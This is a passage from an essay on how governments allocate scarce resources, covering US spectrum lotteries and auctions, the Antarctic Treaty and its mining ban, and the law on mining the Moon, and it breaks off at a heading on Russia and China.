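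The public may have lost more from delays in licensing than from the government giving licences away. Economists who studied the cellular licences of the 1980s found that customers gained at least ten times as much each year as the phone companies. The libertarian magazine Reason (2024) blames the allocation process for holding back cellular networks until the 1980s, when engineers had designed them during the Second World War. This exaggerates the delay, because the early designs needed electronics that became affordable only much later.

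There were 734 cellular markets, with two licences each. The FCC held hearings for the 30 largest markets but was unwilling to hold them for the rest. Congress had allowed lotteries in 1981 but refused to allow auctions, and the FCC awarded the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989.

Each American could enter each market's lottery once. Applicants were supposed to show that they could build and run a phone network, but "application mills" produced the engineering and financial documents for them. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 284 for each licence. Hazlett reports that applicants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, which works out at $1,250 to $2,500 per application. With a 1 in 284 chance of winning, an application was worth making if the licence would sell for more than about $355,000 to $710,000.

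Many were worth far more. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod, in Massachusetts, and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. The sale transferred the frequency to a company that could use it, as Coase's argument predicts, and the dentists kept the money. Under the theory of racing, people should keep entering until the total cost of applications equals the value of the licences. But Hazlett estimates that the Treasury lost several times as much revenue as applicants wasted, so the winners must have kept much of the value as profit.

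### How the auctions work

Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993, when mobile services had become valuable and the government wanted money to reduce its deficit. It exempted over-the-air radio and television. The exemption fits both Hazlett's theory that politicians wanted to keep their influence over broadcasters and Moss and Fein's view that lawmakers thought broadcasting was politically special.

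New Zealand began selling licences in 1989, and its early sales showed that the details of the sale rules matter. The highest bidder paid the amount of the second-highest bid, and there was no minimum price, so one company that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6.

The FCC chose a design called the simultaneous ascending auction, which the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee had helped to develop:

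1. The FCC offers many licences at once. Each bidder pays a deposit that limits how much it can bid for.
2. In each round, bidders submit offers for any licences they want. An offer has to exceed the current highest bid by a set amount.
3. The FCC publishes the results, so bidders can see which licences are becoming expensive and switch to others.
4. A bidder that does not bid on enough licences loses some of its right to bid later. This stops companies from waiting until the end to reveal what they want.
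5. The auction closes on every licence at the same time, once a round passes without any new bids.

Suppose the FCC auctions two identical licences at the same time, and three companies each want one. A licence is worth 100 to the first company, 90 to the second and 80 to the third. If the price of one licence rises above the other, bidders switch to the cheaper one. Both prices rise to about 80, and the two companies that value a licence most win. If the FCC sold the licences one after the other, bidders in the first sale would have to guess the price in the second.

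The design works less well when licences are worth more together than separately. Suppose a company values the northern and southern halves of a region at 100 together but only 30 each. It wins the north for 45, expecting to win the south for a similar price. If a rival bids more than 70 for the south, the company's best option is to stop bidding, and it has paid 45 for a licence worth 30 to it.

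The first auction, in July 1994, took 47 rounds over five days and raised $617 million for ten national licences for paging and similar services. The licences never became profitable, because mobile phones soon replaced pagers. The companies had paid before they knew whether the technology would last, so their shareholders took the loss and the public kept the money. Through 2008, the FCC held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion.

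An auction can fetch high prices without serving the public. *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* points out that rules favouring a monopoly raise the price of a licence but make customers worse off. For example, if a monopoly would earn 100 and two competitors would earn 30 each, a government can raise up to 100 by selling one licence but only up to 60 by selling two, and phone users pay for the difference.

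### Winners who could not pay

Congress also wanted small businesses to win licences. The FCC reserved one set of frequencies, the C block, for them and let the winners pay most of the price in instalments. Bidding closed in May 1996, with winning bids totalling $9.27 billion for 30 megahertz across 493 local areas. By January 1997 the FCC had sold another 30 megahertz in the same areas for $2.52 billion, about 27% as much. Many C-block winners owed far more than their licences seemed to be worth.

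NextWave, the largest winner, had bid about $4.7 billion and paid about $500 million of it. It filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC cancelled its licences and auctioned them again in 2001, when other companies bid about $16 billion. But in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that bankruptcy law prevented the FCC from cancelling a licence over an unpaid debt, and the new buyers did not get the licences. NextWave later sold some of them to Cingular for $1.4 billion, and in 2004 it agreed to sell itself to Verizon Wireless for $3 billion.

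Instalments encourage high bids because the winner can default if the licence turns out to be worth less than the remaining payments. Suppose a licence costs 100, with 10 due now, and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 160 or 20. A bidder that has to pay in full loses 10 on average. If it can default and lose only its deposit, it has an equal chance of gaining 60 or losing 10, an average gain of 25. Selling rights to an untested resource on credit would create the same incentive, and the most optimistic or least solvent bidders would tend to win.

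### Buying back television channels

In a 1996 law, Congress let the FCC give existing television stations a second channel for free, so they could broadcast in digital and analogue at once. The FCC had estimated that these channels could sell at auction for between $11 billion and $70 billion. Stations were supposed to return one channel by 2006, but most viewers still had analogue sets, and full-power stations did not finish switching to digital until June 2009. In 2008, the FCC auctioned some of the frequencies being recovered for about $19 billion.

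Television still occupied frequencies that phone companies wanted, although most households had cable or satellite service. Seizing the channels would have started a long political and legal fight, so in 2012 Congress authorised the FCC to buy them back. The resulting incentive auction ran from March 2016 to March 2017 and combined two sales:

1. The FCC set a target for how much spectrum to clear.
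2. In a reverse auction, it offered each station a high price to give up its channel or move to a less valuable one, and then lowered the offers round by round. A station could leave at any time and keep broadcasting.
3. Software checked whether the stations staying on air would fit into the remaining channels. Once a station would no longer fit, the FCC stopped lowering its price.
4. In a forward auction, phone companies bid for the frequencies that this would clear.
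5. If their bids did not cover the cost, the FCC reduced the target and repeated the process.

Meeting the first target of 126 megahertz would have meant paying stations $86.4 billion, but phone companies offered only $23.1 billion. Their offers covered the stations' price on the fourth attempt, when the target was 84 megahertz. Gross revenue was $19.8 billion, of which 175 stations received $10.05 billion and more than $7 billion went to reduce the federal deficit. Nearly a thousand stations had to change channels.

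Free licences therefore became expensive to take back, but the original winners did not receive all the money. Many owners had paid market prices for their stations, and some investment firms had bought stations to sell their channels in the auction. Someone who received a free licence in the 1950s and sold the station in the 1980s had already taken the profit. Governments find early assignments hard to undo partly because, by the time they try, the current owners can fairly say that they paid for their rights.

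### Flexible, tradable and temporary licences

Older licences specified both the service and the technology. The Cato Institute explains that a television licence let its holder provide only television, even if a phone network on the same frequency would have been worth more. From the 1990s the FCC gave mobile companies much more freedom, so they could move from voice calls to internet access and adopt each new generation of equipment without asking for a different kind of licence.

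The FCC's plan for connected cars shows what can happen without that freedom. In 1999 it set aside 75 megahertz for cars to exchange safety information, before the technology was ready. *Rent-Seeking for Spectrum Sharing* (Hazlett, 2023) describes how transport regulators and carmakers including General Motors, Ford and BMW supported the reservation. Many of the expected services developed without using the band, and in 2020 the FCC decided to open 45 of the 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It had reserved the frequencies for a purpose rather than a party, which kept out competing uses without requiring anyone to develop the intended one.

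The lotteries left licences scattered among many owners, but because licences were tradable, companies could combine them. Craig McCaw's cellular company bought licences across the country, and AT&T paid $11.5 billion for the company in 1994.

Time limits have had less effect. The 1927 Act limited licences to three years, but regulators usually renewed them. The short terms mainly gave officials leverage, because a station that needed renewal had a reason not to offend them. Modern mobile licences last longer, typically 10 or 15 years, and their holders also expect renewal. Deadlines for building a network put more pressure on companies that hold frequencies without using them.

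### EchoStar's sales

EchoStar, which owns the satellite-television company Dish, spent over a decade collecting mobile licences. In 2019 Dish promised the Justice Department that it would build a national phone network, as part of a settlement that let T-Mobile buy Sprint. Between 2020 and 2025 Dish's wireless business spent more than $13 billion on the network, according to an FCC order that cites its bankruptcy filings.

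SpaceX alleged in 2025 that Dish "barely uses" some of its spectrum. Dish had already obtained more time to meet its deadlines, but Brendan Carr, the FCC's new chairman, objected to the extension and threatened to revoke the licences. EchoStar then agreed to sell licences to AT&T for $23 billion and to SpaceX for $17 billion. Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) says that Carr "essentially forced" the sales.

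The FCC approved both sales in May 2026. By then the total had risen to $42.6 billion, according to Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026). AT&T has completed its purchase, as Telecompaper's *AT&T completes spectrum buy from Echostar for USD 23 billion* reports. SpaceX expects to receive its licences from a trust in November 2027.

EchoStar did well out of the licences themselves. Dish had bid about $6.2 billion in the incentive auction and $7.3 billion in a later auction for the frequencies that AT&T bought, so their price rose by about 70%. Much of what SpaceX is buying came from two bankrupt satellite companies that Dish acquired for roughly $2.8 billion. In 2012 the FCC let Dish also use those frequencies for a network on the ground, without charging for the change, which made them more valuable. SpaceX now wants them for satellites that connect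 directly to phones, and the FCC has waived its rules to let it use them for satellites, ground stations or both.

The network was a much worse investment. Capacity reports that EchoStar left more than $9 billion in unpaid contracts with companies that own phone towers. The FCC made EchoStar put $2.4 billion in escrow for successful claims, about a quarter of the unpaid amount. In July 2026 a judge released Dish from its promise to build and run a national network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*.

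The build-out deadlines did eventually move the frequencies to companies that wanted to use them. AT&T put some of them into service at 23,000 sites within weeks, under temporary permission, and the FCC (2026) says this raised its 5G download speeds by up to 80%. But EchoStar never lost a licence for missing a deadline, and companies that expect to be able to sell when the regulator loses patience can hoard frequencies with little risk. Cancelling the licences and auctioning them again would have sent the money to the Treasury, but judging by the NextWave case, it could also have led to years in court.

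The sales also reduced the number of companies trying to run a national mobile network from four to three. Small carriers objected. The FCC had also recently approved purchases by AT&T and T-Mobile from UScellular, a regional operator. The FCC argues in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) that SpaceX will eventually compete with the phone companies and may bring prices down. That has become more plausible since May. In October the FCC approved 15,000 satellites for the service (Neenan, *FCC Approves SpaceX Request for 15,000 Direct-to-Device Satellites*, 2026). SpaceX also bought more frequencies and plans to start its own mobile carrier (SatNews, *SpaceX Acquires Grain Management’s 800 MHz Spectrum Portfolio*, 2026). If SpaceX succeeds, there will again be four competitors, but the fourth will be a company that already dominates satellite launches and low orbit.

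Carr describes current policy as a "two-part play" of auctions and private sales, which he expects to release about 300 megahertz by the end of 2027. Congress had let the FCC's power to hold auctions lapse in March 2023, but in July 2025 it restored that power until 2034. The next auction ended in June 2026 at $3.57 billion, according to SatNews' *$3.57 Billion Milestone* (2026). The FCC had held most of those licences since 2015, when two companies backed by Dish gave them up after being refused small-business discounts.

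The FCC is also preparing to auction the upper C-band, which satellite operators use to deliver television programmes. SatNews' *FCC Approves Upper C-Band Order, Allocating $5.6 Billion to SES* (2026) reports that another operator, Eutelsat, is due $504 million. Like the television stations, these operators did not buy their frequencies at auction.

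## Antarctica: suspending claims and banning mining

Nobody has found a mineral deposit worth mining in Antarctica, whereas satellite operators and broadcasters were already making money while governments argued over how to divide orbits and frequencies. Governments have never agreed on who owns the land in Antarctica. They set that dispute aside in 1959 and agreed to ban mining in 1991.

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Britain, New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina. Most of the claims are wedges that narrow towards the South Pole. Britain's runs from 20 to 80 degrees west, Argentina's from 25 to 74 and Chile's from 53 to 90. All three claim the area between 53 and 74 degrees west, which includes most of the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing there.

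Many other countries recognise none of these claims. The United States and the Soviet Union also reserved a "basis of claim", meaning they thought their past exploration entitled them to claim territory later. The United States and Russia, which inherited the Soviet position, still maintain a basis of claim, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023).

### How Article IV suspends the claims

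Twelve governments, including all seven claimants and both superpowers, signed the treaty on 1 December 1959. Under Article IV, in *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), a government that joins does not:

- give up a claim it has already made;
- give up or weaken any basis it has for making one;
- change its position on whether to recognise anyone else's claim.

While the treaty is in force, nothing anyone does in Antarctica can support or undermine a claim, and nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

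Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removed the main reason to race for territory. Courts that decide who owns a remote place usually ask who has governed it, so rival claimants had a reason to build bases. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning territory worth 100, and either can spend 10 on a base that raises its own chance by 20 percentage points and lowers its rival's by the same amount. Each gains by building, whether or not the other does, but if both build, the odds are even again and both have wasted 10. Under Article IV, a base doesn't count as evidence for a claim, so both countries can save the money or spend it on science.

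Countries with claims could sign the Antarctic Treaty because foreign stations on the land they claimed would no longer weaken those claims. The treaty was acceptable to the United States because its scientists could work anywhere without asking permission, and its silence about a claim would not count as accepting it. But the treaty gave no government the power to grant mining rights that all the others would respect.

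The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date. Its twelve original members make decisions together with any later member for as long as that member carries out substantial research in Antarctica. These governments, called consultative parties, must all approve a measure before it takes effect.

### Negotiating over minerals nobody had found

The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty decided it was too early to set rules on minerals, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of the US State Department's handbook on the treaty. In 1970 survey companies asked about prospecting in the surrounding seas, and the treaty's consultative parties took up the question. *Mining and "World Park Antarctica", 1982-1991* (Jackson and Boyce, 2011) describes a failed attempt in 1975 to ban mining and declare a "World Park". In 1977 the parties urged everyone to refrain from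 exploring for minerals while they worked on an agreement, and in 1981 they decided to start formal negotiations.

Geologists had found coal and iron in Antarctica, but not in places where anyone could mine them at a profit. John Behrendt, an American geophysicist, published eight papers between 1981 and 1991, all concluding that Antarctica had no known petroleum or mineral resources. The governments wanted an agreement before anyone made a rich discovery, because it would have given claimants a strong reason to insist on their ownership and other countries a strong reason to deny it.

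### The Wellington convention

After six years of talks, the parties adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (1988) in Wellington, New Zealand, on 2 June 1988. A company would have needed a sponsoring state and gone through four stages:

1. **Prospecting.** The sponsor gave nine months' notice. The company needed no permission, but gained no right to any minerals it found.
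2. **Opening an area.** A commission of member states decided whether to allow exploration in a particular area. A single formal objection was enough to prevent it.
3. **Exploration.** A committee for that area approved a detailed plan and issued a permit. The permit gave the company exclusive rights to explore and, if it passed the next stage, to mine.
4. **Development.** The committee checked the plan again before mining could begin.

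Each committee had ten members: four claimants and six countries without claims, including the United States and the Soviet Union. At least three members had to be developing countries. Approving a company's plan took two-thirds of the votes, with a majority in both groups. If all ten members voted, two claimants or three non-claimants could therefore block a plan.

A country that claimed the area always had a seat on the committee and could nominate the other claimants on it. In Australia's sector, Australia would have needed the support of only one other claimant, from a group it had helped choose, to stop a mine. Where the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap, all three countries would have had seats, and any two could have stopped a mine. The convention gave claimants this influence without recognising that they owned anything.

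It also reduced the advantage of filing first. The committee would treat all applications received within a set period as simultaneous. If rival applicants could not agree among themselves, priority would go to the one whose project included the widest range of countries, particularly developing ones.

The sponsorship rule was stricter than The Metals Company's reading of the seabed rules. Only the country where a private company's management was located could sponsor it, so a business run from Vancouver could not have qualified through a subsidiary in Nauru.

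The negotiators did not settle how to divide the money from mining. Payments from miners would first cover the system's costs. Members would then decide by consensus how to use any surplus, with the aims of promoting Antarctic research and respecting the interests of the countries most directly concerned. Claimants could use the second aim to ask for more. Countries outside the convention had no guaranteed share.

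### Why Australia and France abandoned it

The convention could not take effect unless every claimant joined, so each of the seven had a veto. France was the first to express doubts, according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. In Australia, pressure on the government from environmental groups grew after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. The opposition leader, John Howard, came out against signing. On 22 May Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a ban on mining instead. France's prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined the campaign in August.

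Hawke said in a 1990 speech (PM Transcripts) that the convention rested on the "fallacy" that mining in Antarctica could be safe. Australia also had economic reasons to object. Its Treasury complained about revenue and subsidies. The international lawyer William Bush, in a comment on Jackson's *Who Saved Antarctica?*, describes a mining industry "out to protect its patch" whose interests coincided with those of environmentalists. Australia exports coal and iron ore, so a ban protected its mines from possible competition.

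Most other treaty governments opposed the Australian decision at first. In July 1989 a British minister told Parliament that Britain still intended to ratify the convention (Hansard, 1989). But in February 1990 New Zealand, which had hosted the final talks, set ratification aside, a decision Hawke (1990) welcomed. Nineteen countries signed the convention and none ratified it (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*).

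The agreement's sudden collapse suggests that few governments expected much income from Antarctic minerals. A government that expected to profit from mining there would have had more reason to defend an agreement that had taken six years to negotiate.

### What changes in 2048

The parties took just under a year to negotiate a replacement, the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, usually called the Madrid Protocol. They adopted it in Madrid on 4 October 1991, and it came into force on 14 January 1998. Article 7 reads in full: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

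Many people believe that the ban lasts 50 years and expires in 2048, and some say 2041, counting from 1991. Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls this a common misconception. The ban has no end date. After 50 years, members gain an additional way to change it:

| | Until 14 January 2048 | After that date |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Banned | Still banned |
| Review conference | No member can demand one | Any consultative party can demand one |
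| Votes to adopt a change | Every consultative party | At a conference, a majority of the Protocol's members, including three-quarters of the 1991 consultative parties |
| Ratifications needed | Every consultative party | For a conference's changes, three-quarters of consultative parties, including all those of 1991 |
| Binding rules on mining | Must be in force before the ban can end | Must be in force before the ban can end |

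There were 26 consultative parties in 1991, and a conference could adopt a change only if at least 20 of them agreed, so the seven claimants could block it together. All 26 would then have to ratify the change. Three-quarters of all consultative parties would also have to ratify it, but this would make no difference unless there were at least 35 of them. In 2025 there were 29, so the three newer ones would lose the veto they have today.

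Any proposal to lift the ban must include a binding set of mining rules, with an agreed way to decide whether a mine is acceptable. The rules must also protect the positions of claimants and non-claimants under Article IV. Governments would therefore again have to solve the problem they spent six years on in the 1980s.

The Protocol's weak point is its withdrawal clause. A draft from April 1991 required every consultative party to agree to any change, even after 50 years, but the United States insisted on a looser rule. Under the final text, if a conference adopts a change that has not come into force within three years, any member can withdraw with two years' notice. If a conference adopted new mining rules at the end of 2048 and one country refused to ratify them, the others could give notice at the end of 2051 and be free of the ban at the end of 2053.

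A single country cannot withdraw this way on its own, because a conference has to adopt a change first. A government that wants to keep the ban should try to win the vote at the conference. If it loses and then refuses to ratify the change, it stops the new rules from taking effect but allows every other member to withdraw.

A country that left the Protocol would still belong to the Antarctic Treaty unless it also withdrew from the Treaty. It could send miners, but other members would not have to accept any title it gave them.

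### Russian surveys and claims to the seabed

Russia has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica for decades by sending sound waves into the rock and recording the echoes. In 2020 its state geological company, Rosgeo, said one purpose of its latest work was to assess the prospects for oil and gas. It put the region's potential at about 70 billion tonnes of hydrocarbons, or roughly 500 billion barrels. That is about nine times what Norway had sold from its continental shelf by the end of 2025, but it is an estimate of what might be in the rock, not of what anyone could extract at a profit. Russia told other Antarctic Treaty members that its surveys were scientific. Critics, including some witnesses before a British parliamentary committee in 2024, suspected it was prospecting.

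Equipment alone doesn't show whether a survey is research or prospecting. According to the American handbook, some geological research uses methods "virtually indistinguishable" from prospecting. The practical difference is that scientists must give advance notice of their expeditions and make their results freely available. Rosgeo's statements are good evidence that Russia wants to know what is there, but they do not show that it plans to drill, since a survey is a cheap way to keep that option open.

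Outsiders have found such disputes hard to follow because the consultative meetings are closed. *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reports that in 2026 the minutes of the latest meeting were released within a month, after pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. Fifty-eight states took part in that meeting, in Hiroshima, Japan. Members at the 2023 meeting warned against the myth that the mining ban expires in 2048. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* argues that the ban could still come under pressure because members can ask for a review.

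Some claimants have also prepared claims to the seabed off Antarctica. Because rights to a continental shelf do not depend on announcing a claim, these governments can argue that defining the shelf's outer edge does not enlarge their Antarctic claims. Countries that recognise no claims reply that only a coastal state can have a shelf, and Antarctica has no coastal states. Australia and Norway sent data on their Antarctic shelves to the commission that reviews such limits, but asked it not to consider them for the time being. Britain, France and New Zealand left Antarctica out of their submissions and reserved the right to add it later. Each government kept its legal position without forcing the others to respond, which is also how Article IV works. They would have had much more reason to ask for a decision if they had expected to drill soon.

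### Krill and toothfish

Fishing shows how the same governments behave when an Antarctic resource is worth taking. Soviet ships were already catching krill, a small crustacean that whales, seals and penguins eat, when the parties signed a separate convention on marine life in 1980. Its members set catch limits by consensus at annual meetings in Hobart, Australia.

In the main krill fishery, in the south-west Atlantic, the limit is 620,000 tonnes a year. Members have not divided it into national quotas, so ships compete for krill, which belong to whoever catches them first, until the total catch reaches the limit. Norway, which has the most capable fleet, has taken the largest share. A rule that spread the catch over several zones lapsed in 2024 because members couldn't agree to renew it. In 2025 the total catch reached the limit for the first time, and the season closed early.

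Conservationists worry about fishing concentrated near the Antarctic Peninsula, where many penguins and whales feed. In October 2026, CCAMLR's members again failed to agree on better rules for krill fishing (Eco News, *The Tide Is Turning*, 2026). For the tenth year in a row, they also failed to create a new marine protected area, despite proposals for the western side of the peninsula (Heath, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, 2026). *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) describes growing pressure to expand the catch.

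Decisions require consensus, so the existing rules continue when members cannot agree. This keeps mining banned but krill fishing permitted.

Toothfish, which restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass, was valuable enough to attract illegal boats, which probably caught more of it than legal boats did in the mid-1990s. In response, the members introduced a system in 2000 that uses documents to track each catch to market. Illegal fishing fell sharply, partly because of naval patrols around the French and Australian islands. The main buyers, including the United States and Japan, took part in the system, which made the catch limits easier to enforce because captains who ignored the limits had trouble selling their fish.

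In 2021 Russia refused to approve a toothfish limit around South Georgia, an island that Britain governs and Argentina claims. Britain licensed boats to fish there anyway, and the United States refused to import the catch. Britain's decision shows that even a long-standing member may act without the other members' agreement when the resource is valuable and it believes it owns the territory.

### Good design or poor geology

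The strongest evidence that the treaty's design works is that Article IV survived a war between two countries that claim the same part of Antarctica. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but neither left the treaty, and both took part in the minerals talks that opened in Wellington that June.

The mining ban, by contrast, is still untested, because nobody has yet had a good reason to break it. Ice about two kilometres thick covers most of the continent, and sea ice and icebergs would make offshore drilling expensive. Anyone who treats Antarctica as a model for space, as Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) do in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, is relying on this untested rule.

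The treaty system's design could still discourage mining if it became profitable. A company would have to invest for many years in land to which no government has secure title. Any party to the Protocol could take a dispute over Article 7 to an arbitral tribunal, though the tribunal could not rule on who owns the land. A country that broke up the treaty to reach one deposit would also revive all the claims and risk losing access to the rest of the continent. These obstacles might deter a government from opening a moderately profitable mine. Experience with the fisheries suggests that they would not prevent a very profitable one unless buyers also refused the product.

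### The countries without a vote

In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the United Nations General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. From 1983 Malaysia and other developing countries raised the subject there every year. They called the consultative parties a club, because a country had to pay for substantial polar research before it could vote. They wanted Antarctica to be the common heritage of mankind, like the Area. They also objected to secret negotiations over minerals and to apartheid South Africa's membership.

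The consultative parties replied that any member of the United Nations could join the treaty, and that they were protecting the continent for everyone. They also admitted some of the largest developing countries as voting members: Brazil and India in 1983, and China in 1985. This made it harder to describe the group as a club of rich countries, but the requirements for voting membership stayed the same.

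The critics had a good case against the Wellington convention, under which the governments that wrote the rules would also have decided how to use any surplus mining revenue. The mining ban resolved much of their complaint because it left no mining income to share. Malaysia joined the Antarctic Treaty in 2011, without gaining a vote in its decisions. But countries without fishing fleets still receive nothing from the krill and toothfish that others catch.

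## Outer space: postponing the rules on ownership

The Antarctic Treaty suspended claims that governments had already made. Nobody had yet claimed the Moon in 1967, so governments could ban claims to it altogether. But they did not decide who would own its minerals, and in 1979 they postponed that question again.

Countries that agree on a principle and postpone the allocation can sign before they have settled who gets what. But the likely winner demands a larger share as its lead becomes clear, as in the earlier example of two risk-averse countries.

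### What the Outer Space Treaty settled

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I makes every country free to explore and use space, with access to all areas of the Moon and other celestial bodies. They must do so for the benefit of all countries, but *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) reports that legal scholars generally don't think this obliges anyone to share technology or profits.

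Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation of space, including "by means of use or occupation". A country therefore gains no title to the ground by planting a flag, building a base or mining for decades. Companies can't easily avoid the ban, because Article VI requires governments to authorise and supervise them. A company's deed to a crater would be worth little unless a government enforced it, and enforcing it would look like a national claim.

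Neither article mentions minerals, so it is unclear whether a company can own ice it has dug up. Supporters of mining cite Article I, which grants the freedom to use space, and argue that Article II covers only places. Opponents answer that Article II forbids appropriation by use, and that a company that exhausts a deposit has fully appropriated it.

Lawyers also disagree about how widely extraction is accepted as legal. IISL's *Space Resources* describes an emerging consensus that it is legal, while ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* calls its legality highly controversial among both states and experts. Past practice supports ownership, but only weakly. The United States kept 382 kilograms of rock and soil from the Apollo landings, and in 1993 Sotheby's sold three tiny Soviet samples for $442,500. But most of this material was for science, and taking it did not deprive anyone else of a useful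 deposit.

The treaty also gives a miner some control over ground it doesn't own. Under Article VIII, a company keeps ownership of equipment it lands on the Moon. Under Article IX, a government must consult other countries before its nationals do anything that might harmfully interfere with those countries' activities. According to *Space mining* in The Space Review, the United States has argued that owners of mining equipment keep whatever rights against interference come with it. A company that can't own a crater could therefore still object to others working close to its equipment there.

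### The promise in Article 11

In 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a separate treaty on the Moon. This led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), known as the Moon Agreement, which also covers the rest of the solar system except the Earth. Article 11 makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and commits the parties to set up a regime to govern exploitation once it is about to become feasible.

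The article lists the regime's purposes but contains no percentages, voting rules or procedure for assigning sites. One purpose is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. Both a poor country and the United States could use that wording to ask for a large share.

The agreement is also unclear about mining before the regime exists. Nobody can own natural resources "in place", which suggests somebody could own them after removing them. Scientific missions may use lunar materials to support themselves. But all resource activities must be compatible with the regime's purposes, so a company could start mining and find out years later how much it had to share.

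The trigger for setting up the regime is hard to apply because different activities will become feasible at different times, and the text doesn't specify which of them counts. Turning lunar ice into rocket fuel for use in space, for example, could be profitable long before shipping metal to Earth. Governments would also have to predict feasibility well in advance. If lunar rules took twelve years to negotiate, as the seabed rules did, talks would have to start twelve years before exploitation became feasible, and governments could misjudge that date as badly as Pardo did for seabed mining.

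The Moon Agreement doesn't make anyone responsible for declaring that mining has become feasible. Under Article 18, a third of the parties (six of the 17) can ask for a review conference, which goes ahead if a majority (nine) agrees. But the country closest to mining has a reason to insist that mining isn't feasible until its own equipment is ready, because it will then have the least need to compromise. The General Assembly considered reviewing the agreement in 1994, as Article 18 required, and took no action.

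### Why the space powers stayed out

The L5 Society, an American group founded in 1975 to promote settlements in space, was the best-known opponent of the Moon Agreement. It hired Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had represented the United States in the Law of the Sea negotiations, to lobby against the agreement. Its members feared that Article 11 would work as a moratorium, because no company would invest before knowing the terms. They also feared that an international agency would control future settlements.

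A U.S. Senate committee commissioned three studies of the agreement and held hearings in 1980. The United States had helped negotiate the text but never signed it.

The L5 Society probably gets too much credit. Large aerospace companies opposed the agreement too, and the dispute over seabed mining had already made American politicians wary of common heritage. The Soviet Union, where the society had no influence, didn't sign either. The United States and the Soviet Union could both expect to be among the first to mine the Moon, so they had little to gain from promising to share.

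The agreement came into force in July 1984, after the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria had ratified it. Martinez and Johnson point out that none of the leading space powers has ratified it since. Saudi Arabia gave notice that it was leaving in January 2023, six months after signing the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring the Moon. The timing suggests that it valued cooperation with the United States more than a share in a regime that had not been set up. But it could have stayed in both, as Australia and the Netherlands have.

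### National laws

In November 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own, use and sell any resources they obtain in space, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Congress took the same approach to the seabed in 1980, except that the seabed law also created exclusive licences for particular sites.

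Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Luxembourg's law is open to foreign-owned companies based there, so a small country without rockets can compete to host space miners, much as Nauru sponsors a seabed miner. The lawyer Brian Israel argues in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* that the American law matters less for its content than as a sign of change in who makes space law.

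Governments passed these laws partly because investors wanted certainty. ESIL cites an estimate that mining the ten most cost-effective asteroids would yield $1.5 trillion in profit. Like John Mero's figures for the seabed, such estimates can be far too high, because large new supplies would push prices down. Legal title also doesn't make a mine profitable. Luxembourg's government invested about €12 million in Planetary Resources, an American asteroid-mining company, and lost it when the company ran out of money in 2018.

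In April 2020 President Trump signed an order stating that the United States doesn't view space as a global commons and telling the State Department to object whenever anyone treated the Moon Agreement as customary law. American officials have therefore put their objections on record before anyone has started mining in space, whereas they did not object persistently to the seabed regime.

### The Artemis Accords and safety zones

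Eight countries signed the Artemis Accords in October 2020, and about 60 had signed by early 2026. The Accords aren't legally binding, but in Section 10 the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. Each new signature therefore adds support for the American interpretation of Article II without changing the treaty.

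The Accords also introduce safety zones, areas around an operation where other activities could cause harmful interference. The operator's government announces the zone's location and the nature of the work, and other signatories agree to coordinate with that government before entering. A zone should be no larger than the operation reasonably requires, and it should end when the work does. Signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas.

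These limits would matter most at the Moon's south pole, where the useful places are small. The floors of some craters never receive sunlight and may contain ice, while parts of their rims are sunny most of the time. One design for an ice mine uses mirrors on the rim to direct sunlight onto a dome over the ice, so its operator would need both the rim and the crater floor. If the sunny part of a rim were a kilometre long, a safety zone extending 500 metres from mirrors at its midpoint would cover all of it. Anyone else who wanted to build there would first have to negotiate with the operator, even though the operator would not own the rim.

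A safety zone could therefore become a claim under first possession, although it has two advantages over an ordinary one. It requires actual work, so a government can't reserve a site by filing papers, and it lapses when the work stops. But the Accords don't set a maximum size or give anyone the power to reject a zone that is too large. An operator could also run a machine mainly to keep the zone, like a satellite company that parks an old satellite to hold a valuable orbit.

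### Russia and China

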